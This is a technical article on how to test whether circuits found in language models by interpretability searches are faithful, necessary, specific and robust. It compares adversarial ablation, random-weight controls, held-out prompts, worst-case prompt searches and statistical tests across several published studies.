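Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It also needs other inputs for which a part is supposed to compute exactly the same value, and there may be none if the explanation is very specific. Because the test compares average losses, better results on some inputs can hide worse results on others.

An explanation can also pass a test with random ablations when it leaves out parts with opposing effects. Redwood Research's example is the attention heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) task that make the correct name less likely. Leaving them out raises the score, which can hide the drop from leaving out helpful parts. Redwood suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If an important part is missing, the adversary can add it and show that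 the score changes.

The amount of computation is another problem, because the procedure visits a part once for every path from it to the output. An explanation with ten layers of three parts, each connected to every part in the next layer, has 3^10, or 59,049, paths through the layers.

A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they didn't really know what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. A member of the team later wrote in a review that few people had built on the method, partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which the reviewer thinks they deserve. The low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

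### Every combination of the remaining parts

A different way to strengthen the test is to leave the circuit alone and vary everything else. For a circuit made of edges, the input to a component v becomes

input to v = sum over circuit edges of z(u) + sum over other edges of [ r × z(u) + (1 − r) × z′(u) ]

where z(u) is the live signal, z′(u) is the replacement, and each edge outside the circuit has its own r between 0 and 1. Setting every r to 0 gives the usual faithfulness test, and setting every r to 1 gives the intact model. The stricter requirement is that the output stays the same for every combination of values. In particular, every set of edges that contains the circuit has to be sufficient.

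This catches the earlier example in which the omitted components B and C cancel out. With both ablated, the logit difference is still 3, but restoring B alone raises it to 7 and restoring C alone lowers it to −1. The circuit therefore has to include both.

The requirement doesn't replace the completeness test. It misses backup heads that become active only when the main heads fail, because the circuit is always running. It also doesn't detect a circuit that follows the wrong rule but agrees with the model on all the test prompts. Detecting such a circuit requires different prompts, possibly ones chosen to make it fail.

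A 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small leaves 31,491 other edges, which have 2^31,491 subsets, far too many to test. Random sampling quickly finds simple problems, such as one that appears when a subset contains exactly one of B and C, because half of all random subsets do. But if the damage depends on a particular on-off pattern across 20 edges, only about one random subset in a million will reveal it. An optimiser can find such patterns faster by following the gradient, although it may still miss the worst one.

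Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to prove that no harmful replacement exists within a given range. They call a circuit patching-robust if, for each reference input x,

‖circuit's output on x with replacements α − model's output on x‖ ≤ δ

for every set of replacement values α that some input in a continuous range can produce. To check this, they link two copies of the network. One reads the reference input and the other supplies the replacement values, while the verifier calculates a limit on how far the outputs can differ. On small image models, even tiny changes broke the agreement for circuits found with sampled values, while the new method produced circuits with proven limits.

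This guarantee differs from the every-subset requirement because all the replacement values in a test come from the same input. If B and C cancel on every input in the range, a circuit without them can therefore still pass. The method also takes a lot of computation. A search that removes one part at a time needs a new proof for each attempt, so one pass over GPT-2 small's edges would take 32,491 proofs.

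### Adversarial Parameter Decomposition

The most detailed experiments with the every-subset requirement come from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), divides up a model's weights instead of its edges. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

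W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent measures the incoming signal along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. For a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, training produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which 205 on average matter at each position in a text.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position. Its output, the causal importance g, lies between 0 and 1. A mask m then scales the subcomponent:

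m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

If a subcomponent's importance g is 1, its mask is always 1, so it stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output should not change. If g is 0.4, the mask can range from 0.4 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0.

The program chooses r in two ways. For random ablation, it draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial ablation, it uses gradient ascent to find values of r that increase the KL divergence from the intact model, and resets any value that leaves the range to the nearest limit. Training minimises the sum of five terms:

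L = 0.5 × KL under adversarial masks
 + 0.5 × KL under random masks
 + 0.0002 × importance penalty
 + 0.0001 × frequency penalty
 + 10⁷ × mean squared size of Δ

The importance penalty adds up g^p over all subcomponents and averages the total over positions. The exponent p falls from 2.0 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty gradually becomes more like a count of the subcomponents in use. The frequency penalty multiplies each g^p by

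log₂(1 + sum of that subcomponent's g^p over the batch)

This penalty discourages a subcomponent from serving several unrelated functions. If a subcomponent is fully important at 100 positions, its total penalty before averaging is 100 × log₂(101), or 666. Splitting those positions evenly between two subcomponents lowers the total to 567.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement value. But setting a mask to 0 removes the subcomponent's entire contribution, including its average, so it is much like zero ablation. In one of their examples, removing a subcomponent that probably just keeps signals at their usual size destroyed the prediction.

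Random masks do little damage to the decomposed model. Its loss on ordinary text rises from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the intact model reached after about 27% of its training. The adversary does far more damage, especially when it has more steps:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is worse than that, even though the adversary can change only what the method labels unimportant. The divergence is still rising at 320 steps, so the worst case is unknown. A result for a circuit "under adversarial ablation" is hard to interpret without the number and size of the steps.

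### Pruning with and without an adversary

The same team also tested whether an adversary is needed when a search only selects parts, as circuit searches do. They froze the subcomponents and looked for the ones that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability after pruning.

| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
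|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All others removed | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | | | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the explanation's six parts carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The explanation also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", and it does well with random masks on the original prompt. However, the adversary needed only four steps to reduce the probability of "her" to almost nothing. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but other parts of the model favour different words, and the explanation omits whatever normally suppresses those parts.

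The difference in size is only partly due to the adversary, because the search that found six parts also had a size penalty about 11 times as strong. The comparison is fairer for the task of closing an angle bracket, where the search without the adversary had a penalty only twice as strong and kept 14 parts, compared with 158 when the adversary was used.

In the bracket example, attention subcomponents in three layers pass on information about the open bracket. Removing the group in the earliest of these layers from the intact model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from the 158-part explanation left the probability near 1 when everything outside the explanation was ablated, but with adversarial masks the probability was 0.021. In this case, the adversarial test was a much better guide to which parts the intact model depends on.

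Adversarial ablations don't correct a poor objective, however. These searches rewarded explanations for giving the right word a high probability rather than for matching the model, and the 150-part explanation gives that word a probability of 1.000, while the model gives it 0.586. The method can also use the KL divergence, which would penalise this difference.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most earlier work that selects parts of a network with masks. The cancellation examples make this plausible, but the pruning experiments used subcomponents of one small model and didn't test the published edge circuits. The closest evidence for those circuits comes from the IOI circuit, which was found by hand. It also did much worse when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging heads to remove than when they removed heads at random.

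### When the adversary exploits noise

An unrestricted adversary can also make a correct circuit fail the test. Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant parts each change the logit difference by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards, so that together they have no effect. Random masks typically change the logit difference by about 0.9, because they don't remove equal numbers of each kind. An adversary can change it by 50 by removing only the 500 parts that push it downwards.

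Noise comes from many small effects whose direction varies from prompt to prompt. It resembles the cancellation of B and C, except that B and C have large opposing effects that are the same on every prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues expect such noise in any network that packs many circuits into the same space, and they don't want to count every inactive circuit as part of the explanation.

They solve this by making the adversary choose one set of r values for a whole batch of prompts. If the direction of each small effect is random on each of 64 prompts, the largest average change the adversary can cause in one direction falls from 50 to about 5. If B and C have the same effects on all 64 prompts, restoring B alone is just as damaging as before. Larger batches suppress more noise but can hide a real fault that affects only a few prompts, so the batch size and mix of prompts affect how strict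 the test is.

A shared choice is impossible when the explanation covers a single prompt. In the "princess" example, the adversary could therefore change only subcomponents that the original decomposition had marked as important somewhere in that prompt. The program masked the rest at random. This keeps the adversary away from most of the noise, but it also prevents the adversary from attacking any important subcomponent that the decomposition missed.

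The size of the parts also affects how strict the test is. If two subcomponents always work together, the adversary can still ablate one without the other and do damage that would be impossible if they counted as one part. Likewise, the test is stricter when the adversary can change each edge separately than when it must restore or ablate whole heads.

### How much robustness to ask for

The table of attacks shows less robustness than Bushnaq and colleagues want. They think much more is achievable, but they don't think a decomposition should withstand unlimited optimisation, and they have no firm rule for how much it should withstand. They suggest starting from the intended use. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology needs its knowledge of other subjects to survive that removal and similar ones. It matters less if a carefully tuned combination of ablations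 that nobody would use in practice ruins the model's output on a few prompts.

They also argue that combining explanations requires some robustness. A decomposition could have a separate component for every prompt, each producing the right answer for its own prompt. It would be just a lookup table, but it would pass a test that keeps only the important component. Restoring a component made for one prompt while the model processes another could change the answer, so the every-subset requirement excludes this decomposition unless the components happen not to interfere.

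If S₁ is the set of components that explains one prompt and S₂ the set that explains another, their union should still give the right output on both. A researcher with separate circuits for several groups of prompts can likewise run each group with all the circuits switched on together. This tests the combinations most likely to matter and takes far fewer runs than a long adversarial search.

### Training on one test and scoring on another

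Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP layers. They trained transcoders to match the model's final output under three conditions, then tested each under conditions it had not been trained on. In the first condition, every transcoder receives the signal that the intact model would send to its layer. In the second, each transcoder receives a signal that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third, one layer is replaced at a time. The table shows how much the loss on ordinary text rises.

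| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under a different condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signals from the intact model | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Signals with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with intact signals |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

VPD's loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three conditions. The best transcoders beat it under their own condition, but most did much worse under another. Those trained with errors from earlier layers had learned to compensate for them. This makes each transcoder a worse copy of its own layer, but it would have improved their scores in a comparison under only one condition.

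The contrast arises partly because VPD's training masks different groups of weight matrices at random, so it already includes states that resemble all three tests. The result is still useful for circuit searches because it suggests that varying the ablation during a search makes the outcome depend less on any one ablation.

### Searching directly against the adversary

If a search uses the adversarial test as its objective, that test comes under optimisation pressure too, and VPD is the best available example. Adding the adversary clearly helped, because a decomposition trained with random masks alone had combinations of masks that made its output worse than random. But starting a new search at every training step would be slow, so the program keeps one set of r values from batch to batch and improves it by a few steps each time. Each place in the batch has its own values, but the texts keep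 changing, which makes it hard for the adversary to exploit noise in any one text.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this adversary could get stuck in a poor solution during training and stop finding the real weaknesses, so they start a new adversary for each evaluation batch. At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.57 against the adversary used in training and 0.93 against new ones. The two kinds of adversary work under different restrictions, so the gap doesn't directly measure overfitting. The longer attacks are clearer evidence that a search can do fairly well against the adversary it trains with and still fail against a stronger one.

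The team leaves the usual test, which removes everything unimportant, out of the training loss because they found that including it makes a nearly perfect score trivial to reach without capturing more of the model's computation. They consider random masks harder to exploit and adversarial masks harder still.

The adversarial test also doesn't single out one explanation. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Identical subcomponents would score 1, and untrained ones score 0.01. The runs therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but many subcomponents differ. The researchers think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. It is also unknown whether the method works on much larger models, or how often an edge search trained against an adversary would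 find the true mechanism.

Someone who adds an adversary to a circuit search should therefore keep a stronger one for the final test, with new starting values and prompts that the search has not used. Doubling the number of steps until the damage levels off estimates the worst case better than any fixed number of steps. If the damage keeps growing, it helps to check which edges the adversary restores. A few edges with large effects on most prompts probably belong in the circuit, while thousands of tiny effects that change from batch to batch are more likely to be noise.

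## Controls, held-out behaviour and known mechanisms

An adversarial ablation tests one circuit hard, but only on the prompts at hand. It doesn't show how high the search would have scored with no mechanism to find, or whether the circuit still works on other kinds of sentence. Other checks cover these questions, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, since a circuit that fails them isn't worth testing further.

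### Random circuits of the same size

The easiest control to run is to compare the circuit's score with the scores of random circuits that have the same number of edges. A random selection of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has a 3% chance of including any given edge, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including any given path of three edges. Such a circuit carries almost nothing from the input to the output, so nearly any search will beat it.

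Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used a fairer baseline of random circuits, each built by adding complete random paths from input to output until it reached the required size. They drew 100 of these, and a circuit passed if it was clearly more faithful than at least 90% of them. They also tested against larger random circuits. The size at which random circuits become as faithful as the circuit being tested is more informative than a win at equal size. The published circuits for IOI and the later-year task beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Those for Python documentation and induction, both from small models, beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

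On harder prompts, random edges can be a strong baseline. *Query Circuits* reports that on individual astronomy exam questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of those in a small Llama model, before its circuits beat random ones.

A circuit's margin over random circuits also means little without the circuit's size. Seth and colleagues found circuits whose results were 1.2 to 7.2 times those of random ones. The circuit with the largest margin keeps 371 of its model's 528 components, or about 70%.

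Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size detects only scores that come from size alone. A search that maximises faithfulness will already beat random circuits, so adding the comparison to the objective would change nothing. The comparison also favours the search, which had thousands of attempts while each random circuit had one.

### The same search with nothing to find

A fairer control allows the search as many attempts on random models as it had on the trained one. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, keeps the architecture, prompts, ablation method and search settings the same, and reruns the whole search with several seeds. If the best circuits score 0.6 on random models and 0.9 on the trained one, only the difference of 0.3 can reflect what the model learned.

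*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive.

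*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows how much of a score can remain without training. Its method searches for readable features in a model's internal signals and scores them on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights | Features above 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
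| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Random models reach 36% to 52% of the trained models' advantage over guessing. The threshold of 0.75 removes nearly all the false features in two models but not in Mistral, so each model needs its own control. The test used only one random seed.

For circuits, what a random-model control tests depends on the search objective. If the search rewards right answers, running it on a random model tests whether pruning alone can create the behaviour. If the search rewards matching the model's own output, the same control tests whether small circuits can imitate any network, trained or not.

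A meaningless task is a harder control, because the search can recombine useful parts of a trained model. In the replication of Gao and colleagues' work, pruning did this to predict "is" and "when". This control only suits searches that reward chosen answers. A search that rewards matching the intact model has no behaviour to match, since the model doesn't do the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random weights a low bar. Passing it shows that training mattered, but several incompatible explanations of a trained model could all pass. The paper suggests harder versions, such as randomising only some layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

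These controls test the search procedure, so a search can't exploit them directly, but researchers can by adjusting the settings until the control scores badly. To prevent this, the final run should use new random weights and a new meaningless task.

### Removing the circuit from the model

Removing a large part of any network does damage, so the completeness test, or test of necessity, needs a control too. Li and Subramani remove a random set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, and compute

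necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

Suppose the full model is right 90% of the time, but only 72% of the time with the random set removed and 18% with the circuit removed. The necessity is then (72 − 18)/90, or 0.6.

The test detects when a model doesn't need a circuit that can do the task, but it can't show that the circuit is the whole explanation. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied why models predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". A circuit with at least 85% faithfulness required 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 and 7% to 13% in three other models. Yet removing the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage.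 Any circuit that contains those 20 edges would therefore pass the test, whatever else it includes or leaves out.

Punzo and colleagues also removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for another one. They found no strong backup. This check is useful because it tests for the alternative route directly.

The damage from removing a circuit can be misleading when the replacement values come from contrast prompts. Shi and colleagues found that removing either the IOI circuit or the later-year circuit did more damage than replacing every signal in the model. Apparently, a mixture of live and replaced signals can push the output further from the original than a normal run on the contrast prompt does. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

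A search can also optimise for necessity, as DiscoGP does. It can then pass a necessity test just by including a few indispensable edges, so passing that test afterwards is weak evidence for the explanation. The easiest edges to include may be ones that the model needs for every task.

### Specificity to the task

To find out whether a circuit belongs to one task, researchers can remove the circuits of other tasks and compare the damage. Li and Subramani did this for addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about colours, and two sets of school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task they kept the top 10% of components, then built the task's circuit from those that appeared for at least half of the prompts. Their specificity gap is

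gap = (drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit) − (average drop without the other tasks' circuits)

They also measured consistency, the share of each prompt's circuit that appears in the task's circuit. The table gives the median. RelP is an attribution method that replaces ordinary gradients with a rule for passing importance back through the layers.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
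|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific. Building circuits from neurons instead makes them specific, but most of their neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like those made of neurons.

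The overlap figures are more worrying for anyone who compares methods, because the choice of method affected the circuits' components more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for a single task had an index of only 0.23.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks' circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Removing components that belonged to only one of two tasks usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

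A circuit can be correct even when the gap is small, because two tasks may share steps and nearly every task needs the layers that prepare the input. The gap is uninformative when both removals reduce accuracy to chance, because accuracy can't fall any further. The study removed whole components or neurons, so circuits made of edges could be more specific than its component circuits.

A search rewarded for specificity would tend to drop shared components, including ones the mechanism uses. A researcher who includes this reward should keep some of the comparison tasks out of the search.

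### Prompts from outside the search

A circuit may be necessary and specific but still follow a rule that only works on the search prompts. Testing it on other templates can reveal this. The test has to include the full model, because the circuit isn't at fault if the model fails too.

Punzo and colleagues changed first the sentences, then the possible completions, then both. With new sentences, GPT-2's circuit was right 95% of the time, although Qwen's managed only 33%. With names as completions but the old sentences, the four circuits were right 69% to 89% of the time. When both changed, they failed:

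| Model | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 94% | 52% |

The circuits had passed comparisons with random edges and the removal test, and searches on three different samples of prompts had given nearly the same edges, but none of these results predicted the failure.

A smaller drop is harder to judge. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares the transferred circuit with one found directly on the new prompts, then compares the shortfall with the noise floor from resampling. If the transferred circuit scores 70%, the new one scores 82% and the noise floor is 8 points, the 12-point shortfall is more than noise.

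Another option is to rerun the search on reworded prompts and compare the circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for models that rate texts. As upper and lower reference points, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70% of their edges, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Circuits found before and after the instructions were reworded overlapped about as much as those from the two halves. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well reduced the overlap to between 39% and 56% in one comparison, depending on circuit size.

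A circuit may fail to transfer either because it is wrong or because the model uses different parts for different sentences. Wu and colleagues found very little overlap between the circuits that GPT-2 small uses for different templates of subject-verb agreement. Since the number of templates is unlimited, they suspect that nobody can find one comprehensive circuit for a task. On that view, a claim about a circuit should name the templates it covers, and failure on other templates limits the claim without refuting it.

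New templates stop being independent once anyone uses them to choose a circuit. Fortunately it's easy to write more.

### The worst prompts

An average over prompts can hide a small group of prompts on which the circuit fails. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such groups by pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 contrast prompts and running published circuits on all million pairs. They then examined the pairs where the circuit's output had the highest KL divergence from the full model's.

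| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same contrast prompt, which includes a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" although the original prompt didn't contain it. The later-year circuit gave the same top answer as the model in all ten of its worst cases.

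The researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active when a sentence involves romance, because six of the ten worst IOI pairs mention a kiss or a necklace. Four of those six use the same sentence, though, and the remaining four of the ten involve a basketball. The researchers report further evidence for the pattern, but the ten cases alone don't establish it.

In the original tests of the IOI circuit, both prompts in a pair had the same place and object. Matching the pairs in this way lowers the mean divergence from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of the average failure comes from how the pairs were made, which changed the replacement values. The rare failures remain, and the worst matched pair has a divergence of about 8.8, which is 15.5 standard deviations above the mean.

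Later results for IOI are better. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts. They drew the replacements differently and counted only the top answer, so their finding and the earlier one can both be true.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also work out how many samples a claim about bad cases requires. The largest of 59 independent samples is above the true 95th percentile unless all 59 fall below it, which happens with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 5%. For other cases, the chance that the k-th smallest of n samples is at least the true p-th percentile is

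P = probability that fewer than k of the n samples fall below that percentile

which is a binomial probability with success rate p. To bound the 95th percentile by the 96th percentile of the sample, with 95% confidence, takes 1,282 samples. The pairs must be independent, and a million combinations of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others are not. The formula also bounds only a percentile. No number of samples bounds the worst case, or covers an object that the template never mentions.

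The researchers propose using the divergence on bad cases during the search. This could produce more robust circuits, as adversarial ablations can, but the final test would then need prompts from a separate pool, preferably with new objects and places.

### Tests with a stated error rate

So far, someone has to decide by eye how large a difference matters. Shi and colleagues turned three requirements into statistical tests.

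- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance they chose, any share from 40% to 60% is acceptable.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the remaining model's results should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Each edge should matter more than a useless one. To see how much a useless edge matters, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and measure the change. They repeat this thousands of times, and an edge counts as unneeded only if its own effect is clearly below the top tenth of these changes.

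They tried six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures are the most useful result for someone who wants a better circuit. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or half of those in the later-year circuit, would have little effect on faithfulness.

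The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the other half passes. Passing also means only that the test found no problem, so a test with few prompts is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

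*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later described the tests as the closest existing version of what it recommends. Li and Subramani kept the approach and added consistency and specificity, because necessity and sufficiency don't cover them.

The stated error rates apply only if the circuit was chosen without using the test data. If a search has compared thousands of circuits on the same prompts, the highest-scoring circuit can pass by luck far more often than 5% of the time. Testing one selected circuit on new prompts restores the stated error rate, but testing several requires a further correction.

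### Known and published circuits

The most direct way to test a search is to run it on a model whose circuit is known, such as a Tracr or InterpBench model. The researcher fixes all the settings before the run, then counts how many of the returned edges are correct and how many true edges are missing. This test distinguishes a correct explanation from a wrong one with the same outputs more clearly than any other check.

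Researchers can also use known circuits to test the score. Geng and colleagues compared the InterpBench circuits with altered versions of the same size. Under resample ablation, altered circuits that reproduced the model less well received better faithfulness scores in 0% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the model. Under zero ablation, this rate exceeded 70% for two of the ten models. For one of those two, the altered circuits that wrongly scored better matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the InterpBench circuits did.

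A score also has to rank wrong circuits well against each other, because a real search may never find the right one. In another InterpBench model, the score never ranked an altered circuit above the known one under any ablation, but it misranked 4.5% of the pairs of altered circuits under resample ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation.

A method can overfit to models with known mechanisms, as it can to any other benchmark. Anyone who tunes a search on some of these models should keep others for the final test.

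For ordinary models, the best available reference is usually a circuit that people found by hand. Seth and colleagues took the 15 highest-scoring components from each of six search methods on IOI and counted how many were among the 15 published heads. The three EAP methods found 9 or 10, compared with an average of 1.4 for a random choice. CD-T, which tracks how much of each signal comes from a chosen component, found none. Its circuit was still among the most faithful, scoring 0.89 under contrast prompts and 1.00 under zero ablation.

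The mismatch doesn't prove that CD-T is wrong. Twelve of the 15 components it chose were MLP layers, and the published list contains only heads. Researchers also found that list using one particular ablation, and Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that the circuit contains edges it doesn't need. A published list can show that a search missed a known component, but a component's absence from the list is a poor reason to reject it.

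### MechRL's three validity tests

Khadka used three of these checks to test whether MechRL's circuits were artefacts of its faithfulness reward. Necessity is the model's score f after the circuit is removed, which should be near 0. Specificity, which Li and Subramani define differently, is the score of a random circuit of the same size, which should also be near 0. Component recovery is the number of published components that the circuit contains. The figures are for circuits from the frozen policy on seven behaviours it hadn't trained on.

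| Behaviour | Edges | Necessity | Specificity | Components recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pronoun to match a name | 628 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 9 of 9 |
| Capital of a country | 753 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None published |
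| Multiple choice | 819 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |

Khadka concludes that the circuits capture the actual mechanisms. The figures look excellent, but each test is easy to pass.

The specificity figures show that random circuits of this size reproduce nothing, as one would expect of a few hundred edges drawn from the whole graph. A more informative control would draw random edges from the 3,000 candidates that attribution had already selected.

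The necessity test is easy to pass because the circuits are large and the prefilter favours edges with a big effect. If removing 20 edges is enough to destroy a behaviour, as in the animacy study, a circuit of 480 edges can include those 20 and still misdescribe the rest. It would help to know the smallest number of edges whose removal brings f to zero.

Component recovery could be the strongest evidence, because people found the components without using the reward, but its value depends on what counts as recovering a head. If one edge is enough, random circuits would do about as well as the policy. Each head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 edges, counting both directions, so a random set of 480 edges would include at least one edge of any given head with a probability of 99.8%. Requiring an edge into the head and another out of it would be stricter, particularly for late heads, which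 have few outgoing edges. In either case, the random circuits from the specificity test should get a recovery score too.

None of the three tests checks for unneeded edges. ACDC reached f = 0.94 on the pronoun task with 67 edges, so many of the policy's 628 edges may be unneeded. The tests also do not require prompts beyond the twenty pairs that the search used.

Two of Khadka's other comparisons are better evidence. On nine of ten behaviours, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of edges with the highest attribution scores, a much stronger baseline than random edges. Between 30% and 50% of the policy's edges were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. This shows that the policy contributes something beyond the prefilter. It doesn't show that the extra edges belong to the mechanism,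 because the policy learned to maximise faithfulness.

### The six checks in CircuitKIT

Seth and colleagues built a broader set of six checks into CircuitKIT, and one command can run them all. Three of the checks use F, the faithfulness score minus the fully ablated baseline.

1. **Patching:** F with contrast-prompt values outside the circuit.
2. **Ablation:** F with zeros or means outside the circuit.
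3. **Stability:** the Jaccard index and the rank correlation between searches on different samples of the data.
4. **Robustness:** the circuit's result on altered prompts divided by its result on the original ones. Some alterations keep the right answer and others change it.
5. **Baselines:** the circuit's result divided by that of random circuits and of circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
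6. **Generalisation:** the circuit's result on a related task divided by its result on the original, with F as an alternative measure.

The set is valuable because it includes cases where patching and ablation scores disagree. Across six models and two tasks, patching scores were all at least 0.91, but ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In the clearest case, a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation. Cutting the score off at zero would have hidden that the isolated circuit leaned more strongly towards complying than the full model does on harmless requests.

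High scores also did not predict whether a circuit was useful. Seth and colleagues used ten different rankings of a Llama model's parts to choose which 30% to remove, then measured the remaining accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher patching scores led to lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result covers one model and one task, and the sign of the correlation changed between tasks in their wider study, but it is still a good reason to test a circuit directly on its intended use.

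The six checks don't include removing the circuit from the model, running the search on random weights or looking for the worst prompts. Apart from stability, most of the results come from a single run. Combining the six numbers into one score and maximising it would undermine the checks, because a high result on one could make up for a failure on another.

### What a search may optimise

Any check, including a second ablation, remains independent only as long as its results do not affect which circuit is selected. Someone who reruns a search until the result passes a check has optimised against that check by hand. Some checks can still be used during the search to improve it, provided that a fresh version is kept for the final evaluation.

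| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it misses | Keep out of the search objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits of the same size | A score that comes from size alone | Almost anything a strong search does wrong | No, but including it adds nothing |
| Random weights or a meaningless task | A search that can create the behaviour | A wrong account of a real behaviour | Yes, including when tuning settings |
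| Removal from the model | A circuit the model can do without | Missing steps and unneeded edges | No, if a different removal test remains |
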